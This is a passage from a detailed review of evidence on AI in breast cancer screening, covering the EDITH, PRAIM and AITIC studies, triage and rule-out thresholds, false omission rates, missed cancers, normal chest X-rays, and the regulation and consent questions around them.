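Six other combinations would have missed up to four of the known cancers and cut readings by 19% to 40%, but each would have increased recalls.

The cautious triage rule removed more than a third of the readings without losing any cancer that double reading had found. It also removed about 60 recalls that second readers had requested and arbitrators had upheld, but none of those women turned out to have cancer. All the gain in detection came from the extra review of AI flags, partly because a simulation of triage cannot find a cancer that the original readers missed.

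The extra review was also a good use of time. It took 122 reviews to find each additional cancer, or between 240 and 370 readings if two or three people took part in each review. A second reader in England needs 1,284 readings to find one additional cancer. About 90% of the reviews took a minute or less. More than half of the rejected flags concerned something that had not changed since the woman's last mammogram, which Mia did not take into account.

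Differences of one or two cancers are too small to rank the schemes by detection. The differences in workload are more reliable, but they depend on how many arbitrators settle each flagged case. The researchers' preferred scheme reduces readings by 31% with one arbitrator and by 19% with three.

Panel size matters even more if the AI replaces every second reader. Sossavi and colleagues warn that this may just move the work to arbitration, and cite an Australian simulation in which an extra 15 women in every 100 needed arbitration. Skipping the second reader saves 100 readings per 100 women. In Aberdeen an arbitration takes about twice as long as an ordinary reading, so 15 arbitrations would take as much reader time as about 30 readings with one arbitrator and 90 with three. The warning therefore holds for services that use panels, but a service with a single arbitrator would keep most of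 the saving.

GEMINI has no interval cancer results yet, so cancers that both the readers and the AI missed are absent from the table. The simulations also assume that radiologists would read a case just as well if they knew no second person would check it. Mia could not read about 10% of the examinations sent to it, so the savings across a whole screening service would be smaller.

### The EDITH trial

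England began a much larger trial, EDITH, in November 2026. CNA's *England launches world's largest AI-aided breast cancer screening trial* (2026) reports that it will cost £10 million and involve nearly 700,000 women over three years. The Cancer Letter's *NHS launches world's largest AI-assisted breast cancer screening trial* (2026) confirms that recruitment has started.

The trial's registration, ISRCTN's *Artificial intelligence to help healthcare professionals detect cancer in the UK breast* (2025), describes three arms. Women in the control arm have ordinary double reading. In the second arm, one person reads the mammogram and the AI then acts as the second reader. In the third, which resembles MASAI, the AI scores the mammogram first, then one person reads it if the score is low and two if it is high. These readers can see the AI's result, and cases with very high scores always go to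 arbitration. At least one person reads every mammogram in all three arms.

About 30 centres will run all three arms, with each clinic day randomly assigned to one of them. Each centre will also be randomly assigned an AI product. BBC's *Major breast cancer screening AI trial to begin* reported plans to test five products. Towards the end of the trial, the researchers will run the products on the same mammograms, which should show how much the results depend on the choice of AI.

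EDITH's main outcomes are cancer detection and recall. The researchers will look for a difference of at least one cancer per 1,000 women, about the gain MASAI found in its interim results, and will accept up to two additional recalls per 1,000. Interval cancers are a secondary outcome, and the main analysis will come before the researchers have counted them. The NHS could therefore face pressure to adopt a scheme on detection results alone, while the question of overdiagnosis is still unresolved.

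The later analysis could be much more precise than MASAI's. Each arm should have about 220,000 women, and earlier English data suggest about two interval cancers per 1,000 women over three years, or about 440 per arm. If AI made no difference, the confidence interval for the ratio would run from roughly 0.88 to 1.14, or slightly wider after allowing for grouping by clinic day. That would comfortably rule out the largest increase considered acceptable in MASAI.

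EDITH will not fully separate the effect of triage from the effect of showing readers the AI's result, because readers in the triage arm see that result. It will test AI as a second reader in live use and measure how much arbitration this creates. Each AI arm will have a control group from the same centres.

The Royal College of Radiologists welcomed the start of recruitment but warned, in *Real potential but not a quick fix*, that the trial will not meet the immediate need for more radiologists to cut patients' delays. Reading mammograms is only part of a breast radiologist's job, and any woman recalled with AI's help still needs someone to examine her.

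## The PRAIM study of normal tags and late warnings

In MASAI, the AI's score determined how many people read each mammogram. Germany's PRAIM study kept two readers for every woman and let them decide how long to spend on each case. The software tagged more than half of the examinations as normal before the radiologists opened them. If a radiologist called one of the most suspicious examinations normal, the software then warned them.

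Germany invites women aged 50 to 69 for screening every two years. Two radiologists read each examination independently. If either finds it suspicious, a consensus conference of at least three radiologists decides whether to recall the woman.

### Decision referral

PRAIM grew out of an approach called decision referral, in which the AI decides the cases it is confident about and refers the rest to a person. *Combining the strengths of radiologists and AI for breast cancer screening* (Leibig, Brehmer and colleagues, 2022) simulated this approach on old mammograms from German screening sites. The AI scored each examination from 0 to 1, classing those below a lower threshold as normal and those above an upper threshold as suspicious. The radiologist's original decision stood for everything in between. The table gives the results from two sites whose images were not used to train the AI.

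| | Sensitivity | Specificity |
|---|---|---|
| One radiologist without AI | 87.2% | 93.4% |
| AI deciding every case | 84.6% | 91.3% |
| Decision referral, with the AI clearing 63% of examinations | 89.8% | 94.3% |

The AI was less accurate than the average radiologist over all cases but more accurate on the cases where it was confident, so combining the two worked better than using either alone. The lower threshold sets the trade-off between work saved and cancers found. With the upper threshold unchanged, sensitivity was 91.0% when the AI cleared 44.5% of examinations and 88.3% when it cleared 73.8%.

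Sensitivity here is the share of cancers found by double reading that a single reader would have found. The data contained no interval cancers, so the AI was not penalized for missing a cancer that both readers had also missed. The simulation also assumed that radiologists would accept every confident AI decision, right or wrong, so it could not show how they would respond to the AI's advice.

In PRAIM, the AI only advised, and radiologists made every decision. The developers set the thresholds so that about 60% of examinations would get a normal tag and 1.5% could trigger a warning. The rest carried no mark.

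Leibig and colleagues held back the AI's suspicions until after the first read to avoid biasing the radiologist. But the normal tag appears in the worklist, so before looking at the images, the reader already knows that the AI found nothing and has a reason to search less. Readers could also open a list of only tagged-normal examinations and read them in sequence. Such a session would contain almost no cancers, so we would expect more misses because of the low prevalence effect.

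### More cancers found, but no randomisation

*Nationwide real-world implementation of AI for cancer detection in population-based mammography screening* (Eisemann, Bunk and colleagues, 2025) reports results for 461,818 women screened at 12 sites between July 2021 and February 2023. The 119 radiologists chose, case by case, whether to use Vara's AI-supported viewer or their usual software. An examination belonged to the AI group if at least one of its two readers submitted a report from the AI viewer. The AI group had 260,739 women, but for 59% of them only one reader had used the viewer. The other 201,079 women were the control group.

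After statistical adjustment, radiologists found 6.7 cancers per 1,000 women in the AI group and 5.7 in the control group, an increase of 17.6% (95% confidence interval 5.7% to 30.8%). They recalled 37.4 women per 1,000 in the AI group and 38.3 in the control group, so the AI did not appear to increase recalls.

The adjustment was necessary because many radiologists chose their software after seeing the tag. Some read the tagged-normal examinations in the AI viewer and then switched to their usual software for the rest. The AI viewer at first lacked synchronised zoom, which is useful for suspicious cases, and consensus conferences ran more smoothly when all readers had used the same software. As a result, 46.7% of examinations in the control group had no normal tag, compared with 40.6% in the AI group. Nearly all cancers were in untagged examinations, so this difference alone would have made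 the control group's detection rate about 15% higher.

The researchers had not expected this behaviour and had to change their analysis plan. Their new method balanced the two groups for the AI's tag and for the set of radiologists who read each case. It gave the most weight to sets of radiologists who often read both with and without the AI viewer, and little weight to those who nearly always read one way.

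The recall result depends heavily on this adjustment. Before adjustment, the recall rate was 44.5 per 1,000 in the AI group and 38.4 in the control group. The tags cannot explain that gap, because the AI group had fewer untagged examinations and should have had fewer recalls. Presumably the radiologists who used the AI most already tended to recall more women. The researchers checked their method with a placebo analysis that should have shown no effect, and it found a difference of only 0.8%. But no adjustment can rule out hidden differences between the groups as randomisation would. Vara also funded the study and employs three of its authors.

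Much of the gain was in ductal carcinoma in situ, which rose from 0.8 to 1.4 per 1,000 women. Invasive cancers rose from 4.8 to 5.2, an increase that chance could explain. Overdiagnosis is therefore a greater worry here than in MASAI, where most of the additional cancers were invasive.

### Where the readers' time went

Radiologists in the AI group spent a median of 16 seconds on examinations tagged normal, 30 seconds on unmarked ones and 99 seconds on those that triggered the warning system. The means were much higher, at 39 seconds for examinations tagged normal and 67 seconds for all the others. The next table uses the means because total time depends on them.

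| AI group | Tagged normal | Not tagged normal |
|---|---|---|
| Examinations | 154,891 | 105,848 |
| Estimated reading time | 3,360 hours | 3,940 hours |
| Cancers found | 20 | 1,659 |
| Cancers per 1,000 women | 0.13 | 15.7 |
| Reading hours per cancer | 168 | 2.4 |
| Recalls per cancer | 95 | 5.8 |

The estimate assumes two readings per examination, both at the speed measured in the AI viewer, but many second readings were done in other software, where the researchers could not time them. Using the median reading time instead of the mean gives 69 hours per cancer, which may be closer to the time readers spent looking if interruptions inflated the means. Neither figure includes the consensus conferences that readers requested for 8,032 of the tagged-normal examinations.

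Even at the lower figure, finding a cancer in the tagged-normal group took nearly three times as much reading as finding one with a second reader in England. Although radiologists spent less time on each tagged-normal case, there were so many that together they took up almost half of all reading time, but they yielded 1.2% of the cancers.

The tags may not have caused the fast reading. The researchers could not time the control group, and a radiologist may need only 16 seconds for a plainly normal mammogram with or without a tag.

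The warnings were a far better use of time. In the AI group, 3,959 examinations scored above the upper threshold. For 2,233 of them, at least one radiologist using the AI viewer called the case normal and saw a warning that marked the suspicious region. Radiologists changed their minds in 1,077 cases, and consensus conferences recalled 541 of those women, of whom 204 had cancer. That is one cancer for every 11 warnings. If both readers saw every warning and the mean reading time was 2.4 times the median, as it was for tagged-normal examinations, reading these cases would have taken about 300 hours, or less than an hour and a half per cancer.

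Radiologists would probably have found some of these 204 cancers without the warning, although Eisemann and colleagues write that they would have missed them all. According to the description of PRAIM's public dataset, a warning counts as accepted if any one reader changed their assessment. The other reader may already have found the cancer, and one suspicious reading is enough for a consensus conference. Based on Leibig and colleagues' figures, each reader misses about 13% of the cancers that double reading finds. At that rate, several hundred cancers in the AI group would have been seen by only one reader.

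The adjusted comparison between the groups is a better measure of the additional cancers detected, but it is imprecise. Its confidence interval, from 0.3 to 1.7 per 1,000 women, corresponds to about 80 to 440 additional cancers in the AI group. The warnings could therefore have added all 204 cancers or fewer than half of them.

Radiologists also rejected more than half of the warnings. The researchers do not yet know how many of the women in those cases had cancer, so they cannot say whether radiologists should have trusted the AI more.

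### Did the tag make readers careless?

The software also classified the control group's examinations but showed the results only to radiologists using the AI viewer, so examinations tagged normal can be compared between the two groups. The rates and intervals below are calculated from the published counts, without adjustment.

| Examinations the AI classed as normal | AI group | Control group |
|---|---|---|
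| Examinations | 154,891 | 107,164 |
| Sent to a consensus conference | 5.2% | 5.1% |
| Women recalled | 1,905 (1.23%) | 1,162 (1.08%) |
| Women who had a biopsy | 82 | 86 |
| Cancers found | 20 | 25 |
| Cancers per 100,000 women (95% interval) | 12.9 (7.9 to 19.9) | 23.3 (15.1 to 34.4) |

The detection rate in the AI group was 0.55 times the rate in the control group, with an approximate 95% confidence interval from 0.31 to 1.00. At the control group's rate, radiologists in the AI group would have found 36 cancers instead of 20. We would expect a lower rate if the tag made readers less careful, as wrong AI results did in the experiments on automation bias. But the difference is barely distinguishable from chance, and the way readers chose their software could have produced it.

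A radiologist who noticed something in a tagged-normal examination had good reasons to finish the case in the usual software, which had better zoom and made consensus conferences easier. If neither reader submitted a report from the AI viewer, the cancer counted towards the control group. Eisemann and colleagues describe radiologists switching because of the tag, not because of what they saw in the images, so switching over a finding is only a possibility. But if just seven of the control group's 25 cancers had moved there this way, the true rates would have been about equal.

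The radiologists and sites also differed between the groups, and these raw counts are not adjusted for that. Some radiologists in the control group must have seen the tag in the worklist before they switched software. If the tag made radiologists careless, including those readings in the control group would have made the difference between the groups look smaller than it was.

Radiologists in the AI group recalled slightly more of the women tagged normal than the control group did. If the tag had simply made them read carelessly, they should have recalled fewer. Fewer of the women they recalled went on to have a biopsy, which could mean that the AI group had fewer cancers to find or that its readers recalled the wrong women. To settle the question, researchers would have to randomly assign tagged-normal examinations to be read with the tag visible or hidden, then count the interval cancers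 in each group.

### The simulation with tagged cases unread

Eisemann and colleagues also estimated what would have happened if nobody had read the AI group's tagged-normal examinations. They counted all of these examinations as normal, which removed the 20 cancers and the 1,905 recalls from the group's totals. The adjusted detection rate was still 16.7% higher than in the control group, and the recall rate was 15.0% lower.

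Reading fell by 56.7% because the AI had tagged that share of examinations across both groups. *Ten Years of Artificial Intelligence in Screening Mammography*, a 2026 review, points out that such savings depend on where the operator sets the threshold and are not inherent to the technology.

Vara's *PRAIM*, a company article about the study, stresses that detection still improved when no radiologist reviewed the cases tagged normal, and calls this "a practical path forward". But the improvement came entirely from the cases that people still read, partly with the help of warnings. A service could use the warnings and still read every examination. Compared with that option, leaving the tagged-normal examinations unread would have meant missing 20 more cancers, or about 36 if careful readers would have found them at the control group's rate. It would also have spared 1,885 women a false alarm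 and saved about 3,360 hours of reading.

The simulation has no data on interval cancers. This does not affect the count of 20, because ending the reading cannot lose a cancer that the readers missed anyway. But without those data, nobody can tell whether radiologists found so few cancers because few were visible or because they looked too quickly.

Norwegian data give a rough idea of what the follow-up might show. *Retrospective evaluation of a CE-marked AI system* (Hovda, Larsen and colleagues, 2025) applied a later version of Vara's software to about a million old examinations, all of which had received ordinary double reading.

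| Examinations with the lowest scores | Cancers found at screening | Interval cancers |
|---|---|---|
| Lowest 50% | 21 of 5,977 (0.4%) | 342 of 1,812 (18.9%) |
| Lowest 70% | 107 of 5,977 (1.8%) | 625 of 1,812 (34.5%) |

The share tagged normal in PRAIM lies between these two rows. At the Norwegian rates, 100 to 140 of the women tagged normal in PRAIM's AI group would have had an interval cancer within two years, at least five times as many cancers as the readers found. Most of these cancers were probably not visible at screening. Hovda and colleagues found that interval cancers with low AI scores were more often of an aggressive type than those with high scores, which suggests that the low-scoring cancers had grown quickly.

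Some of these cancers would have been visible, however. Byng reports in *AI-based prevention of interval cancers in a national mammography screening program* that radiologists had overlooked 374 of 2,396 German interval cancers (16%), which were therefore classed as false negatives. If the same share applied here, PRAIM's readers overlooked perhaps 20 visible cancers among the tagged-normal examinations, about as many as they found. The true number is probably lower, because the AI also detected little that was suspicious in these images.

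The Norwegian results are also an argument for giving tagged cases at least a quick look. Of the 107 screen-detected cancers in the lowest-scoring 70%, both radiologists rated 12 at 3 or more out of 5 for suspicion. So the AI's misses include some cancers that people find easy to see. A brief look might catch these, much as rapid review of cervical smears caught a larger share of the serious abnormalities than of the mild ones.

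Eisemann and colleagues planned to study interval cancers and rejected warnings after two to three years of follow-up, but they do not appear to have published those results by December 2026. The University of Lübeck's *PRAIM* project page gives April 2025 as the study's end date and lists only the original paper's findings. A newer German study, *AI software as a third reader in breast cancer screening* (Lehnen, Polenske and colleagues, 2026), avoids the problem of readers choosing their software, because every mammogram had both double reading and a separate AI analysis. But it examines AI as a third reader and does not test normal tags. Meanwhile, Vara reports that 40% of Germany's screening centres use its AI, which processes more than 80,000 mammograms a month.

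## Leaving low-risk mammograms unread

PRAIM's radiologists read every mammogram, so Eisemann and colleagues could only simulate leaving the ones tagged normal unread. The AITIC trial in Córdoba, Spain, came closer to a live test of rule-out. *AI-based triage and decision support in mammography and digital tomosynthesis* (2026), by Elías-Cabot, Romero-Martín and colleagues, reports on the trial, which covered 31,301 women screened between March 2022 and January 2024.

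### The AITIC trial

Each woman's images went through two strategies in parallel. In the standard strategy, two radiologists read them without AI. In the AI strategy, Transpara first scored them on the same 1-to-10 scale as in MASAI. Examinations scoring 1 to 7 counted as normal without being read by a radiologist, and two radiologists read the rest with AI support. OncoDaily's *AI-Based Triage and Decision Support in Mammography and Digital Tomosynthesis* gives the counts below, except the numbers of women recalled, which are calculated from its percentages.

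| | Standard double reading | AI strategy |
|---|---|---|
| Examinations that people read | 31,301 | 11,384 |
| Readings | 62,602 | 22,768 |
| Women recalled | about 1,500 (4.8%) | about 1,720 (5.5%) |
| Cancers found | 198 (6.3 per 1,000) | 228 (7.3 per 1,000) |

The AI strategy cut readings by 63.6% and found 15.2% more cancers (95% confidence interval 6.6% to 24.4%).

As in the MAVARIC trial of cervical smears, the paired design lets the researchers see which cancers each strategy missed. It also gives a fairly precise comparison with far fewer women than in MASAI. Both strategies found the same 174 cancers, the AI strategy alone found another 54, and standard reading alone found another 24. Eleven of those 24 were in examinations that the AI strategy left unread. The other 13 were in examinations that two radiologists had read with AI support and passed.

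Rule-out therefore lost 11 of the 198 cancers that standard reading found, or 5.6%. Unread examinations cannot lead to a detected cancer or a recall, so the AI-supported reading of the other examinations must account for all 54 extra cancers and the rise in recalls. If Córdoba had kept the AI support and also double-read the low-risk examinations, it would have found about 239 cancers instead of 228. Finding those 11 would have taken 39,834 readings, or about 3,600 per cancer, nearly three times as many as a second reader in England needs to find one additional cancer. One reader per examination might have found most of the 11 with half as many readings.

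Recalls rose by 14.8% (confidence interval 9.0% to 20.6%). The researchers had decided in advance to accept a rise of up to 5%. The whole interval lies above that limit, so recalls failed the test conclusively. Allegretto's *Mammography AI approach finds more breast cancers, reduces workload* reports that recalls passed, but the trial's abstract reports the opposite. About one in seven or eight recalled women had cancer under either strategy, so the additional recalls found cancer about as often as ordinary ones.

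Córdoba's rules may have contributed to the rise in recalls. According to *Impact of real-life use of artificial intelligence as support for human reading*, an earlier study of the same programme, Córdoba recalls a woman if either reader requests it, with no arbitration. English arbitrators turn down about a third of readers' recall requests, so a programme with arbitration might have kept more of the gain in detection than of the rise in recalls.

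AITIC cannot show whether rule-out leads to more interval cancers. Standard reading caught the 11 cancers in the examinations that the AI strategy left unread, so doctors could treat them before they caused symptoms. Overdiagnosis is also a concern, as in the earlier studies, because the AI strategy found 35% more carcinomas in situ but only 10.1% more invasive cancers.

### Three false omission rates

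AITIC tested a single threshold. Bernstein, Chung and colleagues (2026) show how to compare many in *A novel statistical framework for quantifying risks and benefits of AI automation*. They used 114,229 old screening mammograms from the University of California, San Francisco. Doctors diagnosed cancer within a year of screening in 864 cases (0.76%). The radiologists had recalled 716 of these women at the time and missed the other 148.

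The researchers scored every mammogram with Mirai, an open-source model that estimates the risk of cancer within a year. They then calculated what would have happened if nobody had read the mammograms at or below a given score. They measured the harm in three ways, each time dividing a number of cancers by the number of mammograms left unread.

| | Cancers counted | Threshold 0.05 | Threshold 0.20 |
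|---|---|---|---|
| Examinations ruled out | – | 41,127 (36%) | 85,220 (75%) |
| Gross false omission rate | All cancers ruled out | 49 (0.12%) | 223 (0.26%) |
| Net false omission rate | Only those that radiologists had caught | 30 (0.07%) | 141 (0.17%) |
| Adjusted net false omission rate | The net count minus any additional cancers that radiologists find in the examinations they still read | −9 (−0.02%) | 121 (0.14%) |

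The gross rate is the ordinary false omission rate. It overstates the harm of rule-out, because radiologists had also missed 19 of the 49 cancers below the lower threshold. The net rate excludes those 19, so it measures how many more cancers would be missed if nothing else changed. A service can calculate the net rate only from examinations that people have read, so it has to either calculate it before they stop reading low-risk examinations or have them keep reading a sample.

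The adjusted rate allows for the possibility that radiologists may read the remaining examinations better. They would have fewer to read, cancer would be more common among them, and the radiologists would know that the AI had not cleared them. The last row of the table assumes that radiologists would find 30% of the cancers they had previously missed in the remaining examinations. At the lower threshold, that is about 39 of 129, which is more than the 30 lost.

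### The break-even point

The 30% is an assumption. Bernstein and colleagues also tried 10%, 50% and 70%, and they stress that nobody knows the true figure. At 10%, the lower threshold would lead to 17 more missed cancers than ordinary reading. A safer approach is to calculate how much improvement a threshold requires and then ask whether it is plausible. Rule-out causes no net loss if

**share of previously missed cancers that readers now find ≥ caught cancers ruled out ÷ missed cancers among the examinations still read**

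The next table applies this to the published counts.

| Threshold | Examinations ruled out | Caught cancers lost | Missed cancers still within reach | Share that readers must find |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.03 | 21% | 11 | 142 | 8% |
| 0.05 | 36% | 30 | 129 | 23% |
| 0.07 | 46% | 46 | 112 | 41% |
| 0.09 | 53% | 65 | 104 | 63% |
| 0.11 | 59% | 84 | 97 | 87% |
| 0.12 | 61% | 93 | 91 | Impossible |
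| 0.20 | 75% | 141 | 66 | Impossible |

Raising the threshold makes it harder for better reading to offset the lost diagnoses, because more of the cancers that radiologists would catch go unread and fewer of the ones they miss are left for them to find. At thresholds of 0.12 and above, no improvement in reading could make up for the loss. At 0.20, even if radiologists found all 66 missed cancers left to find, 75 more women would go undiagnosed than before.

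Higher prevalence alone probably wouldn't achieve 23% at the lower threshold. Removing the low-risk examinations raises prevalence among the rest only from 0.76% to 1.1%. In Wolfe's laboratory experiment, cutting misses by about half took a tenfold rise in prevalence, from 1% to 10%.

Many missed cancers are also impossible to see on the screening images. In *Missed and true interval cancers on digital breast tomosynthesis screening mammograms* (Moshina, Larsen and colleagues, 2026), three Norwegian radiologists reviewed the screening images of 46 interval cancers, knowing where each cancer had appeared. Eight had been obvious, ten had shown subtle signs, and 28 had shown nothing that justified a recall. If the same shares applied to the 129 missed cancers, about 50 would have been visible to some degree, and radiologists would have to find 30 of them. The visible share was probably higher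 in San Francisco, where the count covered only one year, because 17 of the 19 Norwegian cancers that had left no trace on the screening images appeared in the second year.

A practice could also use the time saved by ruling out 41,127 examinations to read the riskiest 41,000 or so twice. This would save no time overall, but would shift reading to examinations with more cancers to find. In England, second readers add about one cancer for every ten that first readers find. Radiologists in San Francisco caught 618 cancers in about 41,000 high-scoring examinations, so second readers there might add about 60. That is surely too optimistic, since the radiologists missed only 86 cancers in that group, but about 30 would be enough to offset the cancers missed in the unread examinations.

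In the AITIC examinations that people still read, radiologists with AI support found 54 cancers that standard reading had missed, but missed 13 that it had found. The net gain of 41 was almost four times the 11 cancers missed because of rule-out. But as with the warnings in the PRAIM simulation, most of this gain probably came from AI support that does not depend on leaving anything unread, so using the adjusted rate would wrongly attribute it to rule-out.

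### How much reading a lost cancer is worth

Breaking even on cancers is one possible standard, but it gives no weight to the time saved or the false alarms avoided. At a threshold of 0.05, rule-out would have spared 2,444 women without cancer from a recall, about 81 for each detected cancer it would have missed. At 0.20, it would have spared 5,803, or 41 for each.

Bernstein and colleagues chose 0.20 because it maximises Youden's J, which is sensitivity plus specificity minus 1, and they call this threshold mathematically optimal. But J counts losing one percentage point of sensitivity as no worse than losing one point of specificity. These data contain 131 cancer-free examinations for every cancer, so maximising J means accepting another missed cancer whenever it saves more than 131 readings of healthy women's mammograms. At the 50 readings an hour that MASAI's researchers assumed, 131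 readings take a radiologist less than three hours, and few screening services would knowingly miss a cancer to save that much time.

A better method is to look at each increase in the threshold separately. The last column of this table shows how many readings each increase saves for every additional cancer missed that readers had caught.

| Step in the threshold | Readings saved | Caught cancers lost | Readings saved per cancer lost |
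|---|---|---|---|
| Up to 0.03 | 24,046 | 11 | 2,186 |
| 0.03 to 0.04 | 9,520 | 7 | 1,360 |
| 0.04 to 0.05 | 7,561 | 12 | 630 |
| 0.05 to 0.10 | 22,800 | 45 | 507 |
| 0.10 to 0.20 | 21,293 | 66 | 323 |

The average does not show this pattern. A threshold of 0.05 saves 1,371 readings per cancer lost overall, but the last step saves only 630. In England, second readers need 1,284 readings to find one additional cancer. By that standard, the threshold should be no higher than about 0.04, because above that, reading the low-risk examinations would find more cancers per minute than second reading. The exact limit is uncertain because the lower steps involve so few cancers.

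The right threshold also depends heavily on the AI. Several studies report how many of the cancers that radiologists found would go unread. In an early study, *Can we reduce the workload of mammographic screening* (2019), leaving 47% of examinations unread would have missed 7% of those cancers, although a quarter of the examinations showed cancer, far more than in screening. *AI performance by mammographic density in a retrospective cohort study* covers 99,489 Norwegian women. In *Artificial Intelligence as a Triage Partner in Breast Cancer Screening*, Yao and Chae (2026) describe another Norwegian study, of 30,724 tomosynthesis examinations, which combine X-rays taken from several angles into a layered image of the breast.

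| Source of the data | Examinations left unread | Caught cancers lost |
|---|---|---|
| Mirai, San Francisco | 50% | 7.8% |
| Vara, Norway | 50% | 0.4% |
| Transpara, AITIC | 64% | 5.6% |
| Vara, Norway | 70% | 1.8% |
| Tomosynthesis study, Norway | about 70% | 2.7% |
| Breast density study, Norway | 71% | 3.1% |
| Mirai, San Francisco | 75% | 19.7% |

The studies differ in the women they included, their images and their follow-up, so small differences between their results mean little. But Mirai did far worse than the others, and a service that uses a different product should not base its decisions on Mirai's thresholds. The break-even formula gives a much more favourable result for the Vara data that Hovda and colleagues report. If nobody had read the lowest-scoring 70% of examinations, readers would have had to find 107 (9%) of the 1,187 interval cancers among the rest to break even. They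 would have had to find 21% if the lowest-scoring 80% had gone unread, and 61% if the lowest-scoring 90% had.

### Which cancers the AI misses

A service could judge rule-out by the number of cancers the AI missed alone if those misses were a random selection of cancers. If they were concentrated in one kind of cancer or one group of women, the women affected would bear most of the harm.

In AITIC, nine of the 11 cancers in unread examinations were in tomosynthesis images, although these made up slightly under half of the unread examinations. About one cancer was lost per 1,000 unread tomosynthesis examinations, compared with 0.2 per 1,000 for ordinary mammograms. The AI support did little to compensate, because detection with tomosynthesis was about the same under both strategies. All the improvement in detection came from ordinary mammograms, where it rose by 1.6 per 1,000 and recalls by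 1.3 percentage points. A service that uses both types of image should therefore set a separate threshold for each.

Cancers that the AI misses tend to be small. *An Exploration of Discrepant Recalls Between AI and Human Readers* (van Winkel, Sechopoulos and colleagues, 2025) compared 15 cancers that Lunit's software missed with 11 that it flagged but at least one human reader had missed. The median size was 9 mm for the AI's misses and 21 mm for the human misses. Fourteen radiologists who examined all 26 cases reported calcifications (small deposits of calcium) somewhat less often in the AI's misses, but chance could explain that difference.

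The Norwegian data include many more cancers and show a smaller gap in size. Hovda and colleagues report that invasive cancers found at screening had a median size of 10 mm in the lowest-scoring 70% of examinations and 13 mm in the top 3%. The cancers in these two groups differed more in appearance than in size.

| Appearance of invasive cancers found at screening | Lowest-scoring 70% | Highest-scoring 3% |
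|---|---|---|
| Asymmetry between the breasts | 35% | 14% |
| Mass without spikes or calcifications | 31% | 15% |
| Spiculated mass (one with spikes radiating from it) | 22% | 47% |
| Calcifications alone | 1% | 12% |

Asymmetries and smooth masses are often harmless, and radiologists judge them partly by checking whether they have changed since an earlier mammogram. In the tomosynthesis study that Yao and Chae describe, however, giving the AI earlier images did not significantly improve its accuracy.

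Small cancers can still be harmful. The low-scoring cancers found at screening in Norway were slightly less likely than the high-scoring ones to be of the most aggressive grade (17% against 20%) or to have spread to the lymph nodes (18% against 21%). These differences are small, and about one in six of the missed invasive cancers was high-grade, so the AI's misses should not be treated as unimportant.

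Evidence from other programmes is limited. Zeng, Houssami and colleagues (2024), in *Frequency and characteristics of errors by artificial intelligence (AI)*, reviewed seven studies of AI on real screening mammograms and found little detail about the missed cancers. The fullest description came from a Swedish study, *Identifying normal mammograms in a large screening population using artificial intelligence*, in which seven cancers scored below 6. Three were low-grade tumours of 7 mm or less, but another three measured 20 mm. Six of the seven appeared as spiculated masses in women with dense breasts, whereas in Norway spiculated masses were more common among high-scoring cancers. The Swedish study also found that a lower threshold would have left a fifth of mammograms unread without missing any cancer found at screening.

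Radiologists would probably not have caught most of the interval cancers that would follow unread, low-scoring mammograms. In the review by Moshina and colleagues, 19 of the 46 interval cancers had low scores (1 to 7). Looking back, the radiologists found obvious signs in only one of those 19, and nothing at the site of the cancer in 12.

Studies of patient groups have not found clear gaps in AI performance, but few are large enough to rule them out. *Diagnostic accuracy, fairness and clinical implementation of AI for breast cancer screening*, a British study, found no notable differences between the AI and the first human reader by age, deprivation, ethnicity or breast density. But among women of mixed ethnicity, the AI's sensitivity was 4.8 percentage points lower, with a confidence interval from 16 points lower to no difference. In a companion study, *Impact of using artificial intelligence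 as a second reader in breast screening*, 25 of 29 subgroups contained fewer than 300 cancers. Both studies tested AI as a reader that decides whom to recall, so they do not directly show who would be harmed at the much lower thresholds used for rule-out.

### Normal chest X-rays

Leaving chest X-rays unread is harder to evaluate, because a mammogram reader looks for one disease and a chest X-ray can show dozens. *Autonomous chest x-ray image classification, capabilities and prospects* (Vasilev, Bazhin and colleagues, 2026) reviewed 11 studies. The studies that listed which abnormalities they covered included between 9 and 75 kinds.

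Doctors also disagree about what "normal" means. Nash, Vaz and colleagues (2026), in *Autonomous reporting of ‘normal’ chest X-rays by artificial intelligence*, point out that an unremarkable image for an elderly patient with chronic lung disease would be abnormal for a healthy young adult. After surgery, the software has to distinguish expected changes from complications. Patients with a normal X-ray may also still need further tests, such as a CT scan for a lifelong smoker with a cough and weight loss.

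Two of the reviewed studies illustrate why a single measure of safety can mislead.

| | Danish hospital patients | General population in India |
|---|---|---|
| X-rays with an abnormality | 1,100 of 1,529 (72%) | 3,033 of 1,012,851 (0.3%) |
| X-rays the AI classed as normal | 130 | 1,010,825 |
| Abnormal X-rays among them | 10 | 1,011 |
| Sensitivity | 99.1% | 66.7% |
| False omission rate | 7.7% | 0.1% |

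The Danish system missed fewer than 1% of abnormal X-rays, yet one in 13 of the X-rays it cleared was abnormal, because most of the patients had abnormal X-rays. The Indian system missed a third of the abnormal X-rays but had a very low false omission rate because abnormalities were rare. A hospital therefore needs both measures, calculated for patients like its own. It also needs to know what the system missed, since overlooking an old rib fracture does much less harm than overlooking a tumour.

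The time saved varies widely too. Nash and colleagues report that systems tuned to catch over 99% of abnormal X-rays correctly clear only 28% to 67% of normal ones. Vasilev and colleagues conclude that the technology is ready for clinical use, but they rated five of the 11 studies they reviewed at high risk of bias, and only two of the 11 were prospective. The larger of those two was their own study in Moscow, which reported no false alarms among 575,549 X-rays.

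### Regulation, consent and liability

European regulators now allow both uses. The Lithuanian company Oxipit received the first CE mark, which permits sale in the European Union, for software that on its own reports chest X-rays with no abnormality. According to *Vara wins world's first CE mark for autonomous breast AI* (Constantin, 2026), Vara received the first CE mark for AI that reports clearly normal mammograms without a radiologist reading them in September 2026. A CE mark does not require any screening programme to stop having radiologists read these mammograms.

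British law is stricter. Nash and colleagues explain that UK regulations on medical radiation require a human to sign off every report, which makes autonomous reporting illegal. Their article concerns chest X-rays, but a mammogram is also an X-ray, so the rule presumably applies to breast screening too.

The US FDA recently considered a petition to exempt some radiology AI from review before sale. The petitioners argued that radiologists would readily notice if a change made the software less safe. AuntMinnie's *FDA strikes down radiology AI 510(k) exemption arguments* reports that the agency disagreed, partly because a doctor often cannot confirm cancer from a mammogram without a biopsy. This reasoning applies even more strongly to rule-out, in which no radiologist sees the image. However, the FDA previously allowed AutoPap to clear up to a quarter of cervical smears without human review.

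Consent is a harder problem than approval. In a survey that Nash and colleagues cite, 80% of respondents supported using AI in radiology, but only 5% supported autonomous AI. Nash and colleagues want hospitals to label AI-generated reports and let patients opt out. UK data protection law already gives people the right to refuse fully automated decisions that significantly affect them. An opt-out would add little work if few people used it, although the extra readings would be among the least productive in the service.

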